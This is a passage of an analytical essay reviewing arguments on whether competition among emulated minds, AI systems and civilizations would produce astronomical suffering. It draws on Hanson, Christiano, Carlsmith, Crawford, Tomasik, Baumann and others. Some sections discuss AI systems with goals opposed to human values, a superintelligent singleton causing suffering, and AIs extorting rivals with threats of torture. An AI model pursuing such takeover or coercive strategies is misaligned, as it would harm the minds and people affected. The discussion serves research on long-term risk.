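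Caplan set out the whole argument that July. Most people wouldn't see ems as human, so the law wouldn't protect them, and humans would at first decide whom to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Caplan thinks that, apart from morality and law, employers' only selfish reason not to enslave people is that they don't know how much each worker can do. Copying would remove that reason. An employer could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and demand the same from all the other copies under threat of horrible pain. As the economy grew, treating ems kindly would cost more, and ems bred for docility would be unlikely to rebel.

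Caplan doesn't regard this as a terrible future, because he doubts ems would be conscious. If they weren't, humans would be rich and safe, and nobody would be hurt. But someone who accepts his economics and thinks ems can feel should be very worried.

Caplan's predictions of docility and torture are in tension. He points out that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources on frightening them. If employers copied the most docile people available, they would have little use for pain, and the typical em would be obedient without being terrified.

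Hanson replies that he never ruled out slavery, but denied there was good reason to expect most ems to be slaves. Most people in history were not slaves, even when competition was strong. Threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work, and he thinks the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates with torture. In *Caplan Debate Status* he adds that the first brain scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will.

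He also argues in the book that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. In the example above, an accountant who earns $10,000 and costs $10,000 to run makes no profit for an owner. But if free ems insisted on $15,000 to afford some leisure, an owner who allowed none could keep the extra $5,000, as long as the work didn't suffer, or could undercut the free ems. So low wages protect ems from slavery only when those wages barely exceed the cost of running them.

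The historical evidence doesn't settle the matter. After Caplan told him to read the literature on slavery, Hanson wrote a summary that put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South. Hansen (2016) pointed out in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that the share was at least 25% in Tennessee and as high as 57% in South Carolina, which makes it harder to dismiss slavery as marginal. *One Giant Leap*, an economics paper on emancipation, estimates that ending American slavery produced gains equivalent to a 4% to 35% rise in national productivity. But those gains appear once the harm to the enslaved is counted. Owners have no selfish reason to count it, so a system can be profitable for the people who run it even when it is hugely wasteful for society.

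Peter McCluskey, a commenter on Caplan's July post, argued that human owners would find it hard to supervise workers who lived so much faster. If the workers ran at 1,000 times human speed, an owner who checked on them once a day would leave them alone for nearly three of their years. Other ems would have to manage them, and McCluskey expected these managers to feel some empathy for their own kind. This makes slavery under human masters less likely, but ems could also be cruel to one another.

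### Alexander on drugs and reward switches

Alexander accepts most of Hanson's description of the em economy but dislikes that economy. He points out that *Brave New World* also has low crime, full employment and enough food for everyone, and readers still recognize it as a dystopia. He grants that a utilitarian would struggle to object to people who are really happy working 18 hours a day. He says his own values may be arbitrary and provincial, but he would still fight for them.

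Alexander also expects employers to alter minds far more than Hanson predicts. They could give ems the effect of a stimulant in selected parts of the brain, with no body to damage and a backup copy in case something went wrong. Workers would then be unable to let their minds drift. Employers might also control their workers' reward centers, which he thinks would be a more abject condition than slavery. With both techniques, a worker might never think, or want to think, about anything except her task.

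He thinks it is a short step from there to what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots and its chief executive with an algorithm. Later, automated banks replace its shareholders, and its batteries go into trucks carrying raw materials for other automated companies instead of cars that parents use to take their children to soccer practice. The economy keeps growing but no longer benefits anyone. This is close to Bostrom's world of mindless outsourcers, and everything valuable would be lost, but it would not be an s-risk. Even the drugged workers might not suffer, since their employers could use the reward switches generously.

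In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson accuses Alexander of seeing value only in leisure. Alexander has a demanding job as a psychiatrist and writes long essays in his free time, so he is the sort of person an em economy would copy. Hanson doubts that drugs that stopped him thinking about sex or letting his mind wander would help him get more done. Workers who take breaks are more productive, and this doesn't seem to depend much on motivation. A wandering mind can notice hidden problems and opportunities, and love and sex help people form useful relationships. Human habits evolved because they helped our ancestors, so Hanson expects employers to repair and reuse those habits before discarding them.

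The finding about breaks comes from studies of real workers and is some of the better evidence in the exchange, but it shows only that human minds as they are now need rest. A reader replied under Hanson's post that a small improvement would let a modified em take over an entire industry. If somebody found a change that cut an accountant's hardware cost by 10%, the wage in the example would fall to $9,000 and every unmodified copy would lose $1,000 a year. Hanson answers that people wouldn't yet understand brains well enough to reorganize them. His defense therefore covers only the early em era, and he says he offers no long-term assurances.

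### Values that may not last

The disagreement is partly about whose standards to use. In a passage Alexander quotes from the book, Hanson asks readers who want to prevent the em era to first consider how its residents would see it, including how they would criticize us. He thinks values change less through moral progress than through people adapting to new conditions. On that view, it would be surprising if our own values lasted.

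In a 2021 post, "On Evolved Values", he took this further and argued that our descendants would eventually know, directly and abstractly, that they simply want more descendants. Someone who wants sex, comfort and friendship may stop having children when conditions change, but someone who wants descendants will look for another way to have them. Given enough time, selection should favor people who want descendants.

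Hanson partly changed his mind in *More On Evolved Values*. He now compares the conscious mind to a press secretary that tries to make the rest of the mind look good. An agent might want descendants at a deeper level while its conscious mind sincerely held other ideals that showed potential allies which groups it supported. Different agents would hold different ideals, so their values might be less alien to us than he had thought. But this theory is about which values agents would profess, and we can infer little from it about whether they would be happy.

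A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, wrote that Hanson explicitly doesn't want the future to go well by anything like present human values. Hanson told MIT IDE that he was describing a likely scenario, not advocating it. Either way, he could be right that copied minds would find their lives worth living even if their world contained little of what we care about.

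### Hanson's objections to world government

Hanson accepts that a strong enough authority could keep ems out of poverty. His objections are mostly practical. In 1994 he argued that without a world government or a strong international agreement, some countries would eventually allow copying even if others banned it. Even a world government might miss people who used cryptography to hide their copying. In the book he says that global limits on copying would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.

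He also thought delay would do harm. Computers would keep getting cheaper during the ban, so emulation would arrive more suddenly and the first few ems would have a bigger advantage over everyone else. He preferred to allow copying and, if voters insisted, to tax it and compensate the people who lost their wages. Since total wealth would rise, almost everyone could gain. He admitted that governments often fail to arrange such deals, and that per copy this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

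Secret copying would lower wages across the economy only if it happened on a huge scale, and the large amounts of hardware and power it would then need are hard to hide. This weakens the argument about secrecy. Secrecy is a more serious problem for preventing torture, because a small hidden computer could hold many victims.

More recently Hanson has worried about too little selection. In his 2024 post "Dreamtime Drift", he says that cultures now vary less and face weaker selection pressure, so their members behave less adaptively. In another post, "Directed Culture Trials", he warns that civilizations may rise and fall indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. If he is right, a world government might make the problem worse by leaving even fewer independent cultures to compete.

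In the 2024 post he also concedes that in 2009 he hadn't thought much about how hard and painful it might be to bring back selection pressure. The descendants he imagined living at subsistence might be basically happy once they had adapted to it, but many people could suffer during the transition.

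## The case that agents who value welfare can compete without giving it up

Bostrom and Hanson both expect competition to change what most minds want. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a 2013 essay, "Why Might the Future Be Good?" He wrote that people often picture a future of increasingly cutthroat competition and vanishing empathy, and that this picture is essentially mistaken. His median expectation was a future much more altruistic than the present.

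### Why selection might favor patience

Christiano starts from the premise that almost any long-term goal gives an agent reason to survive and gather resources. Suppose a woman wants to fill the universe with happy people and her neighbor wants to fill it with copies of himself. She would compete for resources as hard as he did, or join with others to stop him, and use her share to make people happy later, because he could take everything else if she started with that. The researcher Carl Shulman has made a similar comparison between rival colonizers of space.

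Evolution hasn't worked like this so far, and Christiano gives two explanations. Animals don't plan for distant goals, so the ones that multiplied had direct urges to eat, fight and breed. Parents also can't choose their children's values, so a woman who devotes her life to ending poverty may have a son who doesn't care about it. Similarly, a charitable foundation has to hire from the general population, and its staff gradually pull it back towards ordinary values.

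Both explanations would stop applying if people could design successors that plan ahead and share their values, as they might with machine minds. Each generation would deliberately shape the next, and the people who cared most about the future would have the most influence on it. Christiano concludes that selection would favor patience. For example, if two equally rich investors both earn 5% a year, but one spends 1% of their wealth each year and the other spends 4%, the first will be about 19 times as rich as the second after a century and about 6,500 times as rich after three.

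If Christiano is right, people's wishes about their own near future will eventually have little influence, and their wishes for the distant future will matter most. He expects these long-term wishes to resemble the moral views people now profess. He guesses that a future built on everyone's long-term wishes would be perhaps 10 times worse, by his own values, than one built on his alone, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He admits that he is thinking mostly of academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

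Christiano's last premise is that a little deliberate effort to do good can outweigh a great deal of indifference. He thinks altruists would be responsible for most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources, because selfish people have little reason to create large populations or to make sure that new minds enjoy their lives. He also finds it implausible that productive minds are happy by a law of nature, so he can't rely on Hanson's reasons for optimism. Without altruists, he thinks, most resources might go to machines that feel nothing, or to minds that crave survival but have no joy.

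This premise is more reassuring about value than about suffering. The altruists' 1% of resources could still make the future good if the other 99% support unfeeling machines, but if the 99% support miserable workers, happy lives elsewhere don't help those workers. Christiano compares how much good each group would do and doesn't estimate how much suffering the indifferent majority might cause.

### Copying a rival until the end

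Christiano returned to the subject in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory. In some games, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could adopt it. Christiano's assumption is looser, since nobody can prove that real agents can copy one another.

If Carlsmith's utilitarian and paperclip maker each start with 100 units of resources, and reinvest everything so that their holdings double every decade, each has 102,400 units after a century to spend on happy lives or paperclips. If the utilitarian instead spent a tenth of her holdings on happiness at the start of each decade, she would end with about 35,700 units, roughly a third of her rival's total. To keep up, she has to postpone nearly all her spending on happiness.

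She would also have to copy the way her rival treats workers. If harsh treatment sped up growth, she would have to be harsh for a century or fall behind. So the assumption could hold, and an agent with good values could win half of all resources, but after a period of enormous suffering.

Christiano was writing about people whose AI systems compete with AI systems that have other goals. Wei Dai, who debated the essay with him, objected that people make mistakes that an obedient AI system would go along with and a rival would exploit, and that they might not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano acknowledged the related problem that people might hand their resources to a system with bad goals because it seemed wise at the time.

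A comment on Carlsmith's 2025 talk helps explain why people disagree so much about the assumption. It noted that "values" can mean the habits that help a creature survive, such as an animal's instincts, or goals that may have nothing to do with survival, such as making paperclips. An agent with a distant goal can adopt whatever habits work. But someone who values honesty or a day of rest for its own sake can't copy a dishonest workaholic without losing what she values.

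### Patient people with bad values

Christiano's argument requires patient people to have fairly good values as well. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that Nazis and religious fundamentalists may also care intensely about the distant future. Crawford models how such groups might spread with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

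dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is a group's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group gains share whenever it spreads faster than average, whether by having children or winning converts. Suppose patient altruists start at 1% and spread at a rate of 1.5, while everyone else spreads at a rate of 1. The altruists reach about 10% of the population after five units of time and 60% after ten, the sort of result Christiano hoped for.

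Crawford then adds fanatics who start at only 0.2% but spread at a rate of 1.8. The equation gives these shares:

| Time | Patient altruists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8 | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| 10 | 18% | 71% | 12% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | under 0.01% |

The altruists peak at about a fifth of the population and then nearly vanish, even though they always spread faster than ordinary people.

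Crawford thinks it implausible that one fanatical group would stay ahead indefinitely. In another version of the model, ten such groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2 and otherwise spread at 0.8. Some fanatical group always outpaces the altruists, but each averages 0.92 over a full cycle, so the altruists eventually outnumber them. The result depends on long-run average rates of spread, which nobody knows. Careful altruism may appeal to people in calm and prosperous times, while fanaticism has often spread quickly when people were frightened and wanted a group to belong to.

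Altruists could also outnumber other groups and still have less power. They may reason better and be readier to compromise, but fanatics are more willing to seize power and silence critics. Crawford also doubts that altruists would have more influence than people who care only about the near term. Someone who knows how much is at stake, and how little she understands, will hesitate before doing anything irreversible, while a selfish ruler may reshape institutions for centuries without thinking about it.

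Crawford concludes that we should be deeply uncertain whether the future will be good. That seems fair, since the growth rates show that patience isn't enough but, being invented, can't show that fanatics are likely to win. Crawford overstates Christiano's confidence, though. Christiano wrote that he wouldn't be too surprised if obstacles to this kind of selection lasted indefinitely. For s-risks, fanatics may be worse than locusts, since some fanatics want their enemies to suffer.

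*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group concerned with the long-term future, adds that patient agents may not have time to build a large lead. After ten years, the patient investor in the earlier example is only about a third richer than the other. If people make the most important decisions early and can't reverse them, centuries of compound growth will come too late to affect those decisions.

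### Problems that agreement can't solve

Carlsmith sets aside two obstacles before testing the strategy-stealing assumption. First, he expects biological humans to become uncompetitive at almost every kind of work. But people might have AI systems earn money and fight wars on their behalf, just as a parent who hires a security guard doesn't need to be good at fighting burglars. Second, AI systems might not pursue the goals people choose, but he supposes that people have learned to make them do so. He then asks whether good values could still be a disadvantage.

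He is optimistic about negative-sum competition, because better technology may help agents make credible promises. Refusing to take part can also help by making a general agreement more likely. Restraint achieves nothing with a locust, which wants the race itself, and Carlsmith compares it to cooperating with a leopard.

Locusts mainly threaten value, though Carlsmith leaves open whether they would be conscious and so able to suffer. He also lists several less exotic ways good values might be a handicap.

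Some winning strategies, such as ruling workers through terror, may themselves cause suffering. This is the most direct route from competition to an s-risk. Liberal societies have competed well for about a century, but Carlsmith thinks this is too small a sample to show which of all possible political systems would win.

Rivals who don't stop to reflect could also cause suffering. Carlsmith imagines an agent whose strategy involves a lot of suffering. The agent would change course if it thought about this, but it never does, so it stays ahead of more careful competitors. A commenter suggested that a race to launch space probes might similarly disadvantage anyone who paused to think.

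Moral constraints are a handicap against a rival that is willing to lie, cheat and steal. If the rival wins, the future may lose value without containing more suffering, since a dishonest paperclip maker needn't hurt anyone once it has won. The handicap matters for suffering when the methods that good agents refuse to use are cruel, such as torturing prisoners for information.

The need to protect fragile beings mainly creates a risk of losing value, though it could also lead to suffering if an enemy took those beings hostage. Biological humans need air, food and protection from attack, and a rival without such dependents can spend the same resources on growth.

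Preventing value drift also puts an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that wants its descendants to share its values has to check them, and may hesitate to send copies of itself to distant stars, where their values could change. A rival that accepts any descendants doesn't have these constraints. The direct loss from giving up these precautions is again a loss of value, because unchecked descendants might end up with almost any goals, including cruel ones.

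Unequal persuasiveness is similar. If some values spread more easily than good ones, good values will lose followers, but this leads to suffering only if the more persuasive values are cruel or callous, as those of Crawford's fanatics are.

### Replies to Carlsmith

One audience member pointed out that bad agents may have handicaps too. Carlsmith agreed, and said it was a little unfair of him to pick whichever rival made good values look weakest. Agents with good values only have to beat the rivals they actually face. A paperclip maker, for example, might have scruples of its own or fragile creatures to protect.

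Another suggested banning locusts and leaving everyone else free to compete. Carlsmith thought this would help if locusts were the only serious problem. But he expects locust-like values to develop gradually, because agents may gain an advantage with each step toward wanting power for its own sake. That would make it hard to say where a ban should begin.

Someone else asked why competition should erode goodness when firms compete by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve those who can pay. An unconscious staple maker and an unconscious paperclip maker could both benefit from trading, even in a world where nobody felt anything.

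In the written comments, one reader estimated an 80% chance, roughly, that resources in space are easier to defend than to seize. On that view, letting locusts compete freely would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. Another comment described vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, as a danger comparable to locusts, because an agent with few resources might be able to use it to destroy everything. Vacuum decay would destroy an immense amount of value, but it would also end any suffering in the regions it reached.

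Another commenter pointed out that if defense is easy, nobody could fight a war to free the inhabitants of a distant colony that began to torture them. This is the most important of the replies for s-risks, because the conditions that protect good agents from locusts would also protect cruel agents from rescuers.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against locusts, though he finds the necessary controls frightening.

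### Whether competition rewards kindness

In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, a talk on worlds with many competing AI systems, Beren (2026) defends competition more strongly than Christiano, who argued that kind agents could keep up with ruthless ones. Beren argues that kindness itself comes from competition. Humans evolved under Malthusian conditions, and affection helped them because groups that cooperated could beat individuals who fought alone. Anger also helped, by making people punish cheats.

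The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game about trust, shows why this might happen again. In one version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, two who cheat get 1 each, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Cheating earns more in a single round. But over ten rounds against someone who starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, constant cheating earns 14 points, while constant cooperation earns 30.

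Beren lists the conditions this kind of cooperation needs. The agents must be roughly equal in power, remember one another's behavior, communicate well and have something to gain from trade. They must also lack the computing power to work out the perfect moment for every betrayal, because agents that could do so wouldn't need general rules such as "do not steal". AI systems might not meet these conditions. One might become far stronger than the rest, and systems that each pursue a single goal would have less to trade than people do.

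A reader of *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, the LessWrong version of the talk, found the evolutionary story plausible but worried that calling these drives "human values" was a sleight of hand. We may value kindness to strangers who can never repay us, and competition needn't reward that. Equality of power matters most here because the minds at greatest risk of suffering are those too weak to punish anyone who mistreats them, so cooperation among the strong may do nothing for them. Forethought makes a related point about factory-farmed chickens, which can't strike or organize as oppressed people have.

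### What a minority could buy

Forethought doubts that most powerful people will come to hold the right values, even with superintelligent advice. Great wealth might make people more generous, because they run out of things to buy for themselves. But today's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away around $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what they would earn at a 5% return. Forethought therefore puts more hope in trade between a minority with good values and everyone else.

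Such trade works best when the two sides want different things. If most people wanted a pleasant society in the Milky Way and a minority wanted as many happy lives as possible, the majority could keep our galaxy and let the minority have the others, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

The minority could also pay for better treatment of digital minds. Suppose the majority owns 980 of 1,000 units of resources and doesn't care how its digital workers feel. If decent conditions would cost the majority 1% of its resources, or 9.8 units, a minority with the other 20 units could pay for them and keep about half its wealth. If they would cost 5%, or 49 units, the minority couldn't cover the full cost. A small group could therefore prevent a great deal of suffering if decent conditions cost little, but much less if employers gained a large advantage from treating workers badly.

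Trade achieves much less when each side always wants more resources and has no use for what the other would do with them, as when one wants as many happy lives as possible and the other wants as many paperclips as possible. The same problem arises with a locust, which would refuse almost any offer to leave a galaxy unburned. Forethought guesses that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with such open-ended wants as in the whole population. If one person in 100 were altruistic, altruists would still be outnumbered nine to one within this group.

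William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Because of these arguments, he now puts it between 5% and 10%. That estimate depends on somebody being able to choose. The essay lists evolutionary forces, irreversible early decisions and power in too few hands among the things that could prevent this.

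Bargaining also creates a danger that Christiano's essay doesn't discuss. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. Such threats work best against people who care about suffering, and those people may be the least willing to make threats in return. They could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat. Another essay warns that if people carried out even a few, the result could be worse than extinction. It leaves open whether rival groups would agree on a legal system to prevent this.

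## The view of suffering-focused writers that competition is one danger among several

Threats of this kind are a central worry for writers who put the reduction of suffering first. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Lukas Gloor calls a moral view "downside-focused" if its main concern is to reduce what is bad. Natural selection is responsible for the suffering on Earth so far, which may give people with such views a reason to support Bostrom's singleton. Many are cautious, though, because a single power that didn't care about suffering could also cause it on an enormous scale. They may care more about what those in power value than about how many powers there are.

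### Tomasik on a world without Darwinism

Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, explains that competition keeps coming back because selection begins whenever things that copy themselves run short of room or energy. Some of them survive by eating or infecting others. Pain came with learning, which lets an animal that has burned itself avoid fire from then on, even if it has not evolved an innate fear of it.

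Cooperation also keeps re-emerging. When food is short, single cells of the slime mold *Dictyostelium* gather and reproduce as a group. In some ant supercolonies, workers help queens they aren't related to. Humans formed tribes, then cities and nations, though people within a nation still compete for money, political office and status. Tomasik asks whether this process will end in a world government but doesn't answer the question.

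He calls the present an "age of spandrels", meaning that most art, science and moral ideas are by-products of evolution that don't help anyone reproduce. Human quirks may therefore have an unusually large influence on the future. He thinks concern for the powerless is an anomaly in the history of life and will probably fade if Hanson is right about a return to subsistence.

Ending competition might not end suffering. A world government with no rivals might simulate prehistoric life, and if the simulated animals could feel, they would suffer as the originals did. It might also use machine minds that learn through something like pain. Tomasik is nevertheless more hopeful about a future without large-scale Darwinism, partly because minds under less pressure would have less need to learn as fast as possible. His examples involve a government that doesn't care about these minds or doesn't realize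 that they feel. These examples are good reasons to distrust a careless government, but a compassionate one could forbid such practices.

### Whether compassion would survive

Tomasik expects powerful agents to keep cooperating with each other because they benefit from it. He is less sure that they will show compassion for animals, or for simple machine minds that can offer nothing in return.

Tomasik finds Christiano's case for the survival of far-sighted altruists plausible, but he doubts that patience will give them an advantage. Companies and rich people already plan shrewdly, and caring about what happens in a million years does little to help altruists displace them. Selfish people who expected to live for billions of years would also plan that far ahead. He thinks selection may remove many of the emotions behind today's altruism, leaving altruism as a minority value.

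His best guess is that the mix of selfishness and altruism in the far future will resemble that of powerful people today, many of whom he considers mildly altruistic but mostly self-serving. He distrusts theoretical arguments for a dramatic change because people can often construct convincing arguments for opposite conclusions. His caution is reasonable, but today's elites live in what he calls the age of spandrels, when selection is weak, so they may be a poor guide to a future where it is strong again.

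### Where competition fits among the dangers

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by their causes. An incidental s-risk arises when agents pursue some other goal and either don't care about the suffering they cause or won't make the sacrifices needed to avoid it. An agential s-risk arises when somebody intends the harm, perhaps out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent, as with hunger and disease among wild animals.

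Competition mainly creates incidental s-risks, though it can also create agential ones through wars and threats. Many of Baumann's examples don't require competition. A monopoly could sell violent games whose characters feel pain, and a dictator without rivals could torture prisoners. He worries least about natural s-risks, partly because nobody has found life elsewhere. He also warns that his examples may cover only a small part of the danger, since future risks may be as hard for us to foresee as the atomic bomb was for medieval scholars.

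Baumann's later *Risk factors for s-risks*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists four conditions that make these outcomes more likely or more severe: advanced technology, little effort to prevent suffering, polarization between groups, and inadequate security. He guesses that a world with all four would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one, because a society that works well in other ways can partly make up for a single weakness. For example, if few people cared about suffering but politics produced fair compromises, those few might still achieve a lot. So Tomasik's altruistic minority could have far more influence in a cooperative world than in a divided one.

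Unchecked competition would probably increase polarization and insecurity. A singleton might reduce both, but the technology would still exist, and the singleton's rulers might not care about suffering.

In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), the philosopher Simon Knutsson adds the ability to create vast numbers of new beings as another condition. A fixed population would limit the number of victims, however badly they lived. Unrestricted copying of beings removes that limit, whether competing firms or a single government does the copying.

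### Three routes from competition to suffering

Suffering may be useful to a producer. Suppose two firms train warehouse robots. Robots that feel pain when they drop a box learn the job in nine days, while painless ones take ten. The firm that uses pain gets its robots to work sooner, and its rival may have to copy it or lose business. Baumann thinks this could happen, because evolution's use of pain suggests that negative signals make learning more efficient. It wouldn't happen if a painless design worked equally well. Sotala and Gloor mention the philosopher David Pearce's idea of minds that run on "gradients of bliss", for which a mistake would mean feeling slightly less wonderful.

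Suffering may also be a side effect that nobody pays to prevent. Suppose it costs $5 to raise a chicken in a crowded shed and $6 in a roomy one. The farmer gains nothing from the bird's misery and might prefer to avoid it, but customers who look only at the price will buy from the crowded farm. A law requiring roomy sheds on every farm would solve this, and so might a better technology. Sotala and Gloor cite West's argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". If meat grown from cells became cheaper than meat from animals, customers who wanted cheap food would stop buying the chickens. Price competition can therefore end suffering as well as cause it, depending on which method is cheaper.

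One side in a conflict may deliberately create suffering to put pressure on its opponent. For example, if two civilizations want the same star and only one cares about suffering, the other could create a billion minds and threaten to torture them unless its rival withdraws. This suffering has nothing to do with production, so more efficient technology wouldn't prevent it and might reduce the resources needed to make the threat.

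Sotala and Gloor propose giving an AI a simple fallback goal in case its main goal fails, but they recognize that this could invite threats. If the fallback goal were to reduce suffering, rival AIs would have a reason to create suffering to control that AI. A singleton with no outside rivals would mostly remove this danger, so avoiding threats is the best suffering-focused reason to want one.

Sotala and Gloor also argue more generally that competition may push civilization in directions that are effectively random with respect to what people value. Many things have to go right for a good life, so random changes will usually be harmful. But a random change might remove love, curiosity or even consciousness without putting anyone in agony.

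### Pure replicators

In *The Universal Plot* (2017), Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute defines a "pure replicator" as an intelligence that is indifferent to how it or anyone else feels and puts all its resources into surviving and reproducing. Such an agent would use pain whenever doing so was efficient. It might also save resources rather than consume them quickly, if that left it with more copies. Gómez-Emilsson thinks genes are probably pure replicators, but people are not.

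Gómez-Emilsson describes the choice between two ways of doing a job as depending on how efficient each is and, for an altruistic agent, on how it feels to the mind doing the work. A simple way to combine these is

score = *e* + *wv*

where *e* is efficiency, *v* is how good or bad the work feels, and *w* is how much the agent cares. Suppose a painful design has an efficiency of 100 and a feeling of −50, while a pleasant design has 95 and +10.

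A pure replicator has a *w* of zero, so it picks the painful design. An agent with a *w* of 0.1 scores the painful design at 95 and the pleasant one at 96, so it picks the pleasant one and gives up 5% of its efficiency. An agent with a *w* of 0.05 scores them at 97.5 and 95.5, so it picks the painful design, as the pure replicator does. Weak concern may therefore change nothing for the workers.

Gómez-Emilsson expects competition to eliminate caring if it doesn't help agents reproduce. A society that rewarded caring would face the same problem as Bostrom's protective country. Gómez-Emilsson hopes to find environments where the reward for caring is so fundamental that no similar environment could do without it, but he doesn't identify one. He thinks pure replicators will probably take over unless somebody creates a singleton early on.

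Pure replicators wouldn't necessarily be miserable. They would fill the universe with bliss, without caring about it, if pleasant states were the most efficient for every task, and with agony or minds that felt nothing if only painful states were efficient. Gómez-Emilsson thinks it more likely that each kind of feeling would be useful for some tasks. His formula shows why an agent that cares about feelings may be at a disadvantage, but not how often the painful design would be the better one.

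### What one dominant power could do

Sotala and Gloor agree that a singleton could prevent almost any bad outcome, including those that competition causes. In 2017 they thought the most likely way for one to form soon was through a superintelligent AI. They also describe several ways such an AI could cause astronomical suffering even without rivals.

A ruler without equals might build workers that feel pain, and it would gain nothing from empathy with them. Its workers might even lack pleasure. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson has suggested that negative emotions prompt specific responses such as fleeing danger, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. A ruler that wanted obedient workers might have little use for workers who built up such resources of their own.

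The AI might also simulate conscious people to study their psychology and then delete them, which Bostrom calls "mind crime". Or its goals might be nearly right but contain a terrible flaw. Some people in Victorian London opposed anesthesia in childbirth because they thought it might cause "lascivious" dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to values like that could preserve a great deal of needless pain. Another mistake would be to give every living person a planet or galaxy with no rules about what happens there, because some owners would almost certainly use theirs for cruelty.

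Even a benevolent ruler might move too fast. Bostrom once estimated that each second of delay in colonizing space means the loss of 10¹⁴ potential lives. An AI that took this figure literally might be driven by its own goal of maximizing happiness to send out robots that suffer, if painless ones would take longer to design.

Sotala and Gloor would still welcome a singleton with good values, and they recommend research on giving AI such values. They also want safeguards that would prevent the worst outcomes if that research failed. They think such safeguards may be easier to design than a utopia, because avoiding torture requires getting fewer details right.

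Some suffering-focused writers report an argument by Carl Shulman that gives some reason to prefer several powers to a callous singleton. Suppose civilizations can build matter that produces as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible from each unit of energy. If even a few of them are kind and hardly any are cruel, the pleasure could outweigh all the suffering in the universe. A callous singleton could prevent anyone from creating that pleasure. But rival powers might create intense suffering to extort concessions. Competition could improve the balance of happiness over suffering while increasing the amount of suffering, and people will disagree about whether that is better.

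### How the verdict depends on the moral view

Classical utilitarians give happiness and suffering equal weight. Strict negative utilitarians count only suffering, so they consider one world better than another only if it contains less suffering. The table applies both weightings to three imaginary futures, counting each happy life as 1 and each miserable life as −1. The numbers of lives are in billions.

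| Future | Happy lives | Miserable lives | Equal weight | Only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that feel nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One mostly kind civilization | 990 | 10 | +980 | −10 |
| Universe split between good and bad civilizations | 600 | 400 | +200 | −400 |

If happiness and suffering count equally, the unfeeling machines are the worst of the three futures, and the split universe is a partial success that improves with every additional happy civilization. If only suffering counts, the unfeeling machines are as good as any future could be. The split universe is then the worst of the three, and its happy civilizations do nothing to make up for the miserable ones. Bostrom regards a world of mindless outsourcers as a catastrophe, but someone who counts only suffering may find it acceptable.

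Many people hold a view between these. In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, David Althaus describes the difference with an "N-ratio", which is how many times more important it is to reduce bad things than to increase good ones. The split universe becomes worse than the unfeeling machines once this ratio exceeds 1.5, because 600 happy lives no longer outweigh 400 miserable ones. The mostly kind civilization is still better than the machines up to a ratio of 99.

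Althaus compares this with an "E-ratio", the amount of good a person expects in the future for each unit of bad. Someone whose E-ratio is higher than their N-ratio has more reason to prevent extinction. If the N-ratio is higher, reducing s-risks becomes more attractive. Two people with the same forecast can therefore disagree about what to do if their N-ratios differ.

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people in which each person constantly felt either as if they were falling in love or as if someone were torturing them. On average, participants said about 75% would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing, which implies an N-ratio of roughly 3. With that ratio, the mostly kind civilization scores +960 and the split universe scores −600, so a fairly ordinary weighting makes the split universe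 look worse than an empty one.

The figure of 3 is rough. Participants may have thought torture is more intense than love, rather than that suffering matters more than equally intense happiness. A second experiment gave people a scale from −100 to +100, and the average was about 72% when both feelings were extreme and 65% when both were mild.

Some philosophers doubt that any ratio of well-being to suffering would be enough. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) sets out an argument from plausible principles that no amount of well-being can compensate for sufficiently deep suffering. Knutsson goes further, holding that the best possible population size is zero. He sees nothing bad about a planet that stays lifeless. He can still care how a world becomes empty, since he accepts that a death can be a disaster for the person who dies.

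Knutsson also objects to gambling on a great future, because the people who would suffer if the gamble failed can't consent to the risk, and different people would benefit if it succeeded. The objection applies both to a race between rival civilizations and to trying to create a benevolent singleton, which may fail.

The numbers in the table also help explain why people who focus on suffering may be unsure about a singleton. Suppose a singleton would have a 60% chance of giving all 1,000 billion people happy lives and a 40% chance of making them all miserable. On average, that is 600 billion happy lives and 400 billion miserable ones, the same as in the split universe. The two therefore have the same expected value under either weighting. A singleton is the better choice if its chance of being cruel is lower than the share of the universe that cruel civilizations would otherwise control.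 It could also be better when that chance is somewhat higher, if rival civilizations would create additional victims through wars and threats.

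## Would numbers grow until everyone is poor?

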